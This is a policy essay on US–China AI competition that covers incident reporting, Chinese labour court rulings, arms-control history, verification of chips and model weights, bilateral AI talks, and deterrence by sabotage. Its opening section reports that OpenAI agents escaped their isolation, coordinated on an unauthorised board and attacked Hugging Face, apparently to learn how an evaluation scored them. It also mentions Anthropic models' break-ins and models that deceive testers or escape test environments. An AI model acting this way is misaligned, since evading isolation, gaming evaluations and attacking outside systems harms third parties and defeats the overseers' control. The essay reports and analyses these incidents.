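American companies have sometimes been slow to detect dangerous behaviour by their own AIs. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, according to its technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation* found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

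Anthropic was even slower. On 30 July it disclosed three break-ins by its models that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. No American official was in a position to notice either company's problem. If China really does have people inside its companies with the power to halt a system, it has something America lacked in July. However, people trained to watch for forbidden content might also have missed agents exchanging technical messages.

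America is better than China at reporting such incidents. Hugging Face could publicly accuse an unknown attacker without asking anyone's permission. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on what had happened, so researchers everywhere could learn from it. If a Chinese company's agents had caused a similar incident, foreigners might never have found out.

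Companies still have reasons to delay reporting incidents. The report of another OpenAI incident, a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, came late. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under the 15-day deadline, a three-day attack could be over well before the state hears of it.

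American employees who speak out can face pressure too. In 2024 *Vox* reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story appeared. The police did not visit anyone, which is a large advantage over China, but a researcher with a family and most of their wealth in company shares might still stay quiet.

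In America, many people can act on a warning about a dangerous AI. OpenAI paused some of its work without being ordered to, state governments can pass their own laws, and Congress can investigate. A president who dislikes safety rules can block a national one, but can't stop every company, judge or journalist from acting. However, each body may wait for the others to act, and one company's pause doesn't stop its competitors.

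Washington can stop a model quickly. The Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, as quickly as the action against Ant. But an American company could challenge such an order in court, which a Chinese company realistically could not, so China has the advantage if the government is right about the danger. China's advantage is therefore clearest in stopping a dangerous model, while America's is clearest in reporting the danger. Since a government can't stop a danger it hasn't heard about, China's greater power over companies is not enough to make it the safer of the two.

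### Court rulings for workers

The LessWrong essay also cites China's courts as a sign that the country would accept slower AI. If a company can't dismiss a worker whose job AI has taken, it has to pay for both the worker and the AI, so it may buy less AI and developers will earn less. American companies can dismiss such workers with hardly any reaction from the government.

In the best-known case, a technology company in Hangzhou gave the work of a quality supervisor called Zhou to AI. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that the company offered him another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and fired him when he refused. The court ruled in his favour. According to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the court reasoned that the company was not in difficulty and that AI had not made it impossible to continue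 his contract. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar decision about a man who collected map data, because his employer had chosen to adopt AI.

In June 2026 a court in Guangzhou published the case of a graphic designer called Wei, whose employer had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance. The judges ordered the employer to pay another 35,000 yuan (about $5,200), according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). They said employers should offer other work or training before ending a contract.

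The national government has since moved in the same direction. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes guidelines reported in November that encourage companies to set an "unemployment buffer period" when they introduce AI on a large scale. Officials are to assess the effect of some projects on jobs and to be cautious in industries that employ many people.

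These measures would slow adoption only a little. According to eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan. That is between ten and eleven months of his old salary. If software could do his whole job, his employer would recover that sum within a year, ignoring the cost of the software. Many workers will never sue. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

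The rulings may also weaken as AI improves. A judge in Zhou's case said that AI could not yet "substantially replace human workers", and a court might decide differently if it concluded that AI could. The government also still supports AI. Its "AI Plus" targets for rapid adoption remain in place, and EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou court published its decision among examples of protecting both AI companies and workers.

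Beijing's motive here is fear of unemployment. About one in six young people can't find work, and The Star reports that over 200 million people already depend on low-paid gig jobs. This fits Shih's picture of a party that puts stability first, and shows that the party will accept some economic cost when AI visibly threatens stability. But a misaligned system might give no warning as visible as the monthly unemployment figures until it was too late.

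### Restraint by the side that is behind

The main objection to this evidence is that China gives up little by showing restraint while it is second in AI. China can also hope that recommending caution will persuade the leading country to slow down, which would help China catch up.

Restraint that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of caution, as an invented example shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China's government is truly cautious about AI. If a cautious government would have a 90% chance of publishing something like Framework 2.0, and one that was merely behind would have an 80% chance, seeing the framework should raise the observer's estimate only to 53%. Suppose instead that Beijing stopped its best developer from releasing a world-leading model. If a cautious government would have a 30% chance of doing this and an incautious one a 5% chance, the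 estimate should rise from 50% to 86%.

One essay argues that China is not acting like a country that is behind and wants to win, because such a country would remove every obstacle that might delay it, and China has instead discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. That choice did slow Chinese developers somewhat, but a government could want independence from American suppliers so that it could race harder later.

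The objection is weaker against the labour rulings. They limit the use of AI in business, where China may not be behind, since Michigan Public reports that Chinese companies are adopting AI on a far larger scale than American ones. A country that holds back in a field where it is ahead does give something up. The rulings show that China is willing to slow AI to protect jobs, though the cost in Zhou's case was less than a year's wages.

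Preventing a loss of control would require a much harder decision, one that China has never faced. Its leaders would have to give up a system that might be the most valuable in the world, on the word of specialists who could not prove the danger, while American developers were close behind.

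## Whether a stronger China makes an agreement easier

The argument that China's rise would make an AI agreement easier is that governments limit a weapon only when none of them expects to win with it. The country ahead has little reason to give up its lead, and the country behind may lock itself into second place by signing a limit. If China caught up with the United States, both governments might decide that neither could win and that they would lose little by accepting a limit. The main historical example is the Soviet Union, which refused to limit its nuclear missiles while it was behind and signed two agreements in May 1972, after it had caught up.

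### The Soviet Union before 1972

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that America and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range bombers and missiles. America had far more of them, so a freeze would have preserved its advantage, and Moscow declined. Johnson pressed for an arms agreement again in his last two years in office, according to a US State Department history. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up defences against missiles, and Kosygin refused. *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969* argues that Johnson and McNamara misjudged the Soviet leaders in believing that an arms race would strain the Soviet economy so badly that Moscow would concede nuclear superiority to America.

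The Soviet Union kept building land-based long-range missiles, and by 1970 it had more than America's 1,054. On 1 July 1968, Johnson announced that the two countries would soon start talks. That day, the broadcaster Bill Downs argued in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (1968) that the Soviet general staff would never have approved such talks from a position of weakness. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. According to an official US Department of Defense history, the Nixon administration took part because the two countries had reached strategic parity. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to missile defences at two sites, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

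Parity and good spy satellites both arrived between 1964 and 1972, at about the same time. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the success of the later talks to the satellites, which by then let each country count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. The dates fit both this explanation and the hopeful argument, so the case cannot show whether parity or satellites mattered more. If satellites mattered more, China could reach parity in AI without bringing an agreement any closer.

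Kosygin's refusal may also have had little to do with the Soviet Union being behind. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* attributes the refusal to the German invasion of the Soviet Union in the Second World War. To someone who remembered the invasion, giving up a defence looked like inviting another disaster, however many missiles each side had.

Parity also came about partly because America allowed it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, the United States halved its Minuteman missile programme and decided unilaterally to accept parity. American leaders show no sign of accepting parity in AI. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America was ahead and "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

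Parity may be easier to accept with nuclear weapons than with AI. The Pentagon history defines parity as both arsenals being large enough, rather than equal. A few hundred warheads that survive an attack can destroy a country, so a government that has them gains little from more. Nobody has identified a level of AI ability beyond which further progress would stop mattering to a rival.

The treaties also did less than an AI agreement would need to do. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* says SALT aimed to limit the growth of the arsenals, not reduce them, so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, later wrote that Moscow might have meant to stop at parity or to seek superiority. *The Nitze Scenario* adds that SALT failed to stop the Soviet build-up. Two countries can add thousands of warheads and still deter each other, but if both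 kept building more capable AI under a loose agreement, they could lose control of it.

If the Soviet case is a guide, the years just before parity are a bad time to seek a deal. The Soviet Union turned down limits while it was catching up, and China may now be in the same position. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is behind America in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Narrowing the gap could make an agreement less likely, even if parity later made it more likely.

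### Agreements between unequal powers

Countries of unequal military strength have often signed arms limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. In 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. China had tested 45 nuclear devices and the United States more than 1,000 when both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, though neither has ratified it.

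These cases show that parity isn't necessary, but the weaker country usually had a particular reason to sign. Japan could not have outbuilt American shipyards, so the treaty protected it from falling further behind, though it came to resent the ratio and left the treaty at the end of 1936. The 1963 ban still let the Soviet Union develop new weapons by testing them underground, and China finished a last series of tests before it signed in 1996. A follower will sometimes accept a limit if it restrains the leader more, or if it leaves open the follower's main way of catching up. A freeze on training larger AI models might restrain America more than China, since America has most of the compute.

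China has been much less willing to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has roughly 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, including retired ones. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join its talks with Russia. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms-control official, replied that China would happily join once the United States had cut its arsenal to China's level. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen that November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

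Fu's reply states the parity argument plainly, and it suggests that China would not accept a limit on AI that kept it in second place. But a country with a small arsenal also depends on hiding it. If inspectors learned where China kept its missiles, an enemy could use that knowledge to destroy the missiles, so Beijing might refuse inspections even at parity. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to change the international order that America defends, so they have no interest in what America calls stability. If he is right, more power would make China less willing to sign an agreement.

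Governments can want an advantage and still reach a deal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how supporters of the ABM Treaty pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador in January 1971 that America would accept a limit on missile defences if the Soviet Union started no new land-based missiles while the two countries negotiated. Each government would be restraining something the other feared. America and China could try a similar exchange in AI even if they were not equals. For example, American companies could limit their largest training runs while Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of models that are good at hacking.

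### Why governments refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals make few deals to limit weapons because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also see secrets that would help an enemy. Such a deal should leave both rivals better off, since when both build weapons they often end up with the same balance of power as before and less money. The usual explanation for the lack of deals is that each fears the other will cheat. A government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but governments refuse because this would expose their secrets.

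In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon while another watches it. If delay costs almost nothing, a deal can hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given month, τ is the chance that the watcher detects it that month if it has not yet succeeded, S is what the two countries together save by having a deal, G is what the cheat gains if it gets the weapon, and k is the monthly cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation.

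Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 5% chance of success each month, the watcher needs a 16% monthly chance of detecting it. At 10% the watcher needs 39%, and at 20% it needs 94%. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the required chance of detection rises when a cheat can work faster. A stronger China could probably turn a secret programme into a leading model sooner, so America would need much better monitoring before it could trust a deal, a problem China already has with America.

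Monitoring also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching country learns so much that it would rather attack or build its own weapons than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected country can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also managed his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting the office or the palaces could show his enemies how to reach him. Washington was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already placed its own people in inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

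Agreements between the world wars also fit this pattern. Governments limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count, but not armies or aircraft, whose limits would have required inspectors. British leaders opposed inspections partly because they might reveal how short of supplies Britain was, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

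Better inspection methods helped later. In the early 1980s, the United States wanted to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections at their own factories either. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American officials designed a sensor for the gate of one missile factory. It could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

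Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that arming. They chose the cases themselves and had much less access to Soviet discussions than to American ones. But the British and American papers they quote, and recordings of Saddam's meetings, are direct evidence that leaders worried about what inspectors would learn.

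Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector or better monitoring from outside could help. But a rival's spies might join the neutral inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new technology for checking compliance can also improve espionage, which may leave governments no more willing to sign. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find agreements easier. China's secrecy therefore makes an agreement harder, because America would need more inspections to trust it and each inspection would put more of Beijing's secrets at risk.

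### Chips, data centres and model weights

An AI agreement would have to limit technology that companies use mostly for ordinary business. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that governments want to restrain military technology without giving up its civilian uses. The same data centre can serve a chatbot and later train a banned model, and it looks the same from outside. Most detailed proposals therefore concentrate on specialised AI chips.

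*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. It divides checking into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. In known data centres, inspectors could use cameras and measure electricity use and network traffic. As a last resort, they could have the power cut off.

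They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site running at 40% of its maximum speed could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, roughly six times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That would not be enough to match the best models of 2026, but better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

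Records of who owns the chips leave gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch attributed 15.7 million to particular companies, 1.1 million to China in general, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began, so delay makes that search harder.

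Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess political obstacles, and China's rise could add a large one. Tracking new chips is feasible as long as most of them come from a few factories outside China. If Huawei and its suppliers learned to make leading chips in large numbers, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories that Beijing considers vital to its security. An agreement would therefore be harder to verify if China reached parity using its own chips rather than imported ones.

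The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst for model weights because, unlike missiles, weights can be copied, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible solution. A developer would rerun a small part of its recorded training in a data centre that both countries trust, and inspectors would confirm that this produced the expected piece of the model. Inspectors would leave with the result of the check but not the weights. This resembles the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. However, the method could be one to six years away, and a dishonest developer might be able to fake a training record that leads to the same weights.

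Two equally advanced countries might each tolerate closer inspection than a leader would, because they would have less to steal from each other. But each could also cheat faster, which would make closer inspection more necessary. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance* describes the Lima commitment as an early sign of limited convergence on AI. The commitment was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted AI to control that decision.

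The talks resumed under Trump. When he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue between their governments. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) quotes Trump as saying they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Former American officials told Chow in July that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That might persuade American sceptics to support the talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose as little as possible.

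Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are nearly identical, except that the technology is "super intelligence" in the American account and AI in the Chinese one. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

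*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither text defines an incident or specifies how much a government must reveal about one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, it might have nothing to pass on.

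On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from China's official news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

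| Date | What the leaders or governments agreed | Form | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments | No inspections or changes to weapons |
| May 2026 | A regular AI dialogue | Officials' statements | Setting up talks |
| September 2026 | Next exchange by November; an incident channel | Separate published texts | Talking and setting up the channel, with no rule on when to use it |
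| 19 November 2026 | People take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken account | Nothing either side could check |
| Announced 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | No details given |

The military understanding is open to wide interpretation. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute counts as "involved" in the decision, and each government can decide which actions are "major". Both armed forces want AI partly because it is fast. Frudd notes that Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He supports the understanding, but warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless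 there are clear rules about which decisions people must make.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction, and a decision on the future of their tariff truce, seem likely to wait until then. It mentions no AI document for Miami. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding would be progress, especially if it defined what counts as a major military action. A rule on which incidents each government must report, and how quickly, would do more to reduce the danger of losing control.

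### How both governments answered calls to slow down

None of these agreements would slow AI development. When Amodei and other American executives called for slower progress in September, each government suspected that a pause would benefit the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" designed to help America.

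Both have since softened their language but not their policies. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also repeated his September remark that whoever wins AI wins.

Chinese experts recognise many of the dangers that worried Amodei. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express (*Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*) that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework mentions models that improve themselves, deceive testers and escape from test environments. This version recommends that developers check safety during training but, like version 2.0, is not binding. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule requires what Amodei proposed, an independent evaluator inside a laboratory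 while it develops a model.

The most detailed Chinese proposal came from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The Korean journalist 최 reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* that Liu wants China and the United States to begin with a common vocabulary for AI risks. They would agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which behaviours count as security incidents, and when developers should slow or stop training because of a growing risk. He prefers adjusting the response to the level of danger over setting fixed red lines. The countries would not have to share model weights or adopt the same industrial policy.

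Liu's question about when to stop training comes closer to a slowdown than anything else in these proposals. It could be useful, because two governments can't keep an agreement to stop at a dangerous point if they disagree about where it is. But Liu also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. Disclosure would help safety, but it would also tell Chinese developers more about the models they are trying to match. Washington could reasonably accept his vocabulary and ask Chinese companies to disclose as much as American ones.

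China's plans for global governance are much broader. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. After the September summit, the Chinese foreign ministry also called for the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Many poorer countries have good reasons to support these plans because they have little influence over American or Chinese developers. But an organisation for sharing the benefits of AI would not necessarily have the power to inspect a data centre or halt a training run, and Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

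A stronger China might win more support for its organisation. That would make an agreement with America easier only if America joined, and America could instead see the organisation as a way for China to write the rules.

### Why the talks made progress in 2026

China's strength in AI helps explain why Washington is talking to Beijing rather than to another government. No other country's models are as close to America's, and Bessent has called the two countries "AI superpowers". But that strength does not easily explain why the talks advanced when they did. The gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026 was close to its average since 2023, and Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue two months before Moonshot released Kimi K3. China may have had to be a serious competitor for the talks to begin, but it may not have had to narrow the gap.

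The accidents of 2026 came too late to explain the May agreement, since OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face until July. Fear of what AI could do may still have contributed to it. By May, Anthropic had withheld a powerful model because of its hacking abilities, and Bessent was talking about keeping such models away from criminals. The accidents better explain the incident channel, which the governments agreed to in September. The channel's purpose fits what had just happened, and the Washington–Moscow hotline likewise followed the Cuban missile crisis.

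Trade explains much of the timing. Bessent, who led the American side, is also one of the main trade negotiators, and the two teams discussed AI during their September trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the September summit, the two countries also extended their tariff truce and China promised to buy American coal, though some analysts thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Two leaders who want a successful summit can easily add a promise to talk about AI, because neither has to give anything up.

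China also had a commercial reason to be friendly in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, Washington had announced its new restrictions on renting American AI chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's unusually warm welcome as an attempt to prevent further restrictions. The two sides still reached their understanding on military AI, which suggests that a dispute over chips does not automatically end the talks. A more serious dispute might end them. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend talks on AI too.

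If trade was the main cause, the strength that helped China get an agreement was mainly outside AI. Washington wants the tariff truce to last partly because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals. China would keep this bargaining power even if its best models fell a year behind.

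## War, sabotage and who holds power afterwards

Even if developers learned to control AI completely, America and China might go to war over it, and whoever controlled the most powerful AI might use it to rule their own country or others permanently. China's rise could make either danger larger or smaller, depending on how strong China became and what both governments expected to happen next.

### Rising powers and war

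In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war becomes more likely as a rising country approaches the strength of the dominant one, a view known as power transition theory. He thought peace was most secure when the countries that benefited from the international order were much stronger than those that resented it. A resentful country that grew nearly as strong might fight to change the order, and he expected it to attack while it was still weaker. According to balance-of-power theory, by contrast, equally strong countries keep the peace because neither expects to win.

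Organski's theory concerns a country's whole strength, and AI is only part of that. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but larger than America's after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. The transition could therefore be years away, or it may already have happened. What the theory predicts also depends on how much China resents the present order, under which it has grown rich.

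Graham Allison of Harvard called the danger of war between a rising power and a ruling one the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athenian growth. Allison also produced the best-known count of past cases. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* covers 16 from the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war. The four exceptions include America's overtaking of Britain in the early twentieth century and the Cold War. Xi raised the trap with Trump at their meetings in May and September 2026.

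Allison counted 12 wars in 16 cases, which, taken at face value, suggests a 75% chance of war between America and China. *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) shows that this figure depends heavily on the choice of cases. Allison's project was considering 14 more, of which only seven had ended in war. Adding them gives 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%. If the true chance of war were 50%, luck alone would produce at least 12 wars in 16 cases about 4% of the time, and at least 19 in 30 about 10% of the time. Only the original list therefore meets the usual 5% standard for showing that war is more likely than not. Only one in seven of the cases since 1950 led to war.

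Hanania also objects that Allison had no clear rule for choosing cases. The list includes Germany overtaking Britain and France in Europe since the 1990s, even though all three were allies, and omits America replacing France in Indochina. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* replies that the project avoided a biased sample by trying to find every case since 1500. But trying to find every case doesn't prevent bias if there is no clear rule for what counts as one. The same page acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power.

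Hanania also compares Allison's method to picking the most aggressive people in a bar, counting their fights, and using the result to predict whether any two strong people will fight. This criticism matters less here because America and China already treat each other as rivals, so Allison's list of rivals is a reasonable comparison. The bigger problem is that most of the wars on the list happened before nuclear weapons existed.

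Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, who study American foreign policy, think a rising country is most dangerous when it stops rising. A country that expects to be stronger in ten years has a reason to wait, but one that expects to be weaker may fight while it still can. They cite Japan's attack on America in 1941, which came after decades of Japanese expansion and months after America cut off most of Japan's oil. If they are right, it would be safer for China to approach parity in AI steadily than for American chip controls to halt it just short of parity.

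### Promises that a stronger country could break

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is the commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. A country about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, because nobody will be able to enforce the promise later.

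Suppose America and China are dividing 100 units of influence, and America is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If they fought today, China would have a 40% chance of taking everything, and each country would lose the equivalent of 15 units in the war. China could therefore expect 25 from fighting (40 − 15) and America 45 (60 − 15). A settlement that gave China 30 and America 70 would be better for both. But once America had its advantage, China would have almost no chance of winning a war, and America could take back the 30. China knows this, so it attacks now, even though neither country wanted a war.

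In this example, China attacks because it expects its chances to fall, much more than because of the size of today's gap. If it expected to still have a 40% chance of winning next year, it could demand the same share then and would have no reason to hurry. If it had only a 10% chance today, its expected payoff from fighting would be −5, and it would give way. The most dangerous follower is one that is strong enough to do serious damage but expects to fall hopelessly behind.

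China's rise could therefore raise or lower the risk of war. Moving from a distant second to a close second in AI would make China more able to attack, but stable parity would remove its reason to do so. Parity would not be stable if both governments believed that self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few weeks into a decisive advantage, because each might then fear falling behind.

The country in the lead can also have a reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to a rival. An American government that saw its lead disappearing might attack Chinese chip factories or data centres to preserve it. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty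 about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to prevent a danger they cannot see clearly.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter an attack

Fearon doubts that AGI would give any country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the country ahead in AGI would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

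A country launching a first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores of bombs, and destroy them all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield might not protect the attacker, because the defender could smuggle a bomb into a port or deliver one underwater. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently because it worries about American missile defences.

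Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

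In the example of two countries dividing 100, nuclear weapons could give China two reasons to wait. If retaliation raised the damage China would suffer in a war to 60, it would expect −20 from attacking. It would also have less to fear from waiting, because it would not have to accept a share of nothing if it could still destroy American cities.

This is a good argument against assuming that the first country to build AGI will rule the world. It is less reassuring for China than for America or Russia, since China has far fewer weapons for an enemy to find. Fearon also accepts that AGI could help a country seize territory its rival doesn't consider vital. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

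Leaders might also fear an AI-enabled first strike even if one were technically impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. The Shenzhen understanding on keeping people in military decisions would not help, because people would make the decision to attack. A narrower gap would make such fears more plausible on both sides, but it would also give each country better AI for hiding and protecting its weapons.

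### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that governments could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

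Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to punish an attacker afterwards, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project in advance. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch an open cyberattack, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. MAIM's supporters want the two governments to communicate, watch each other's projects, and build data centres far from cities, so that these attacks do not lead to a wider war.

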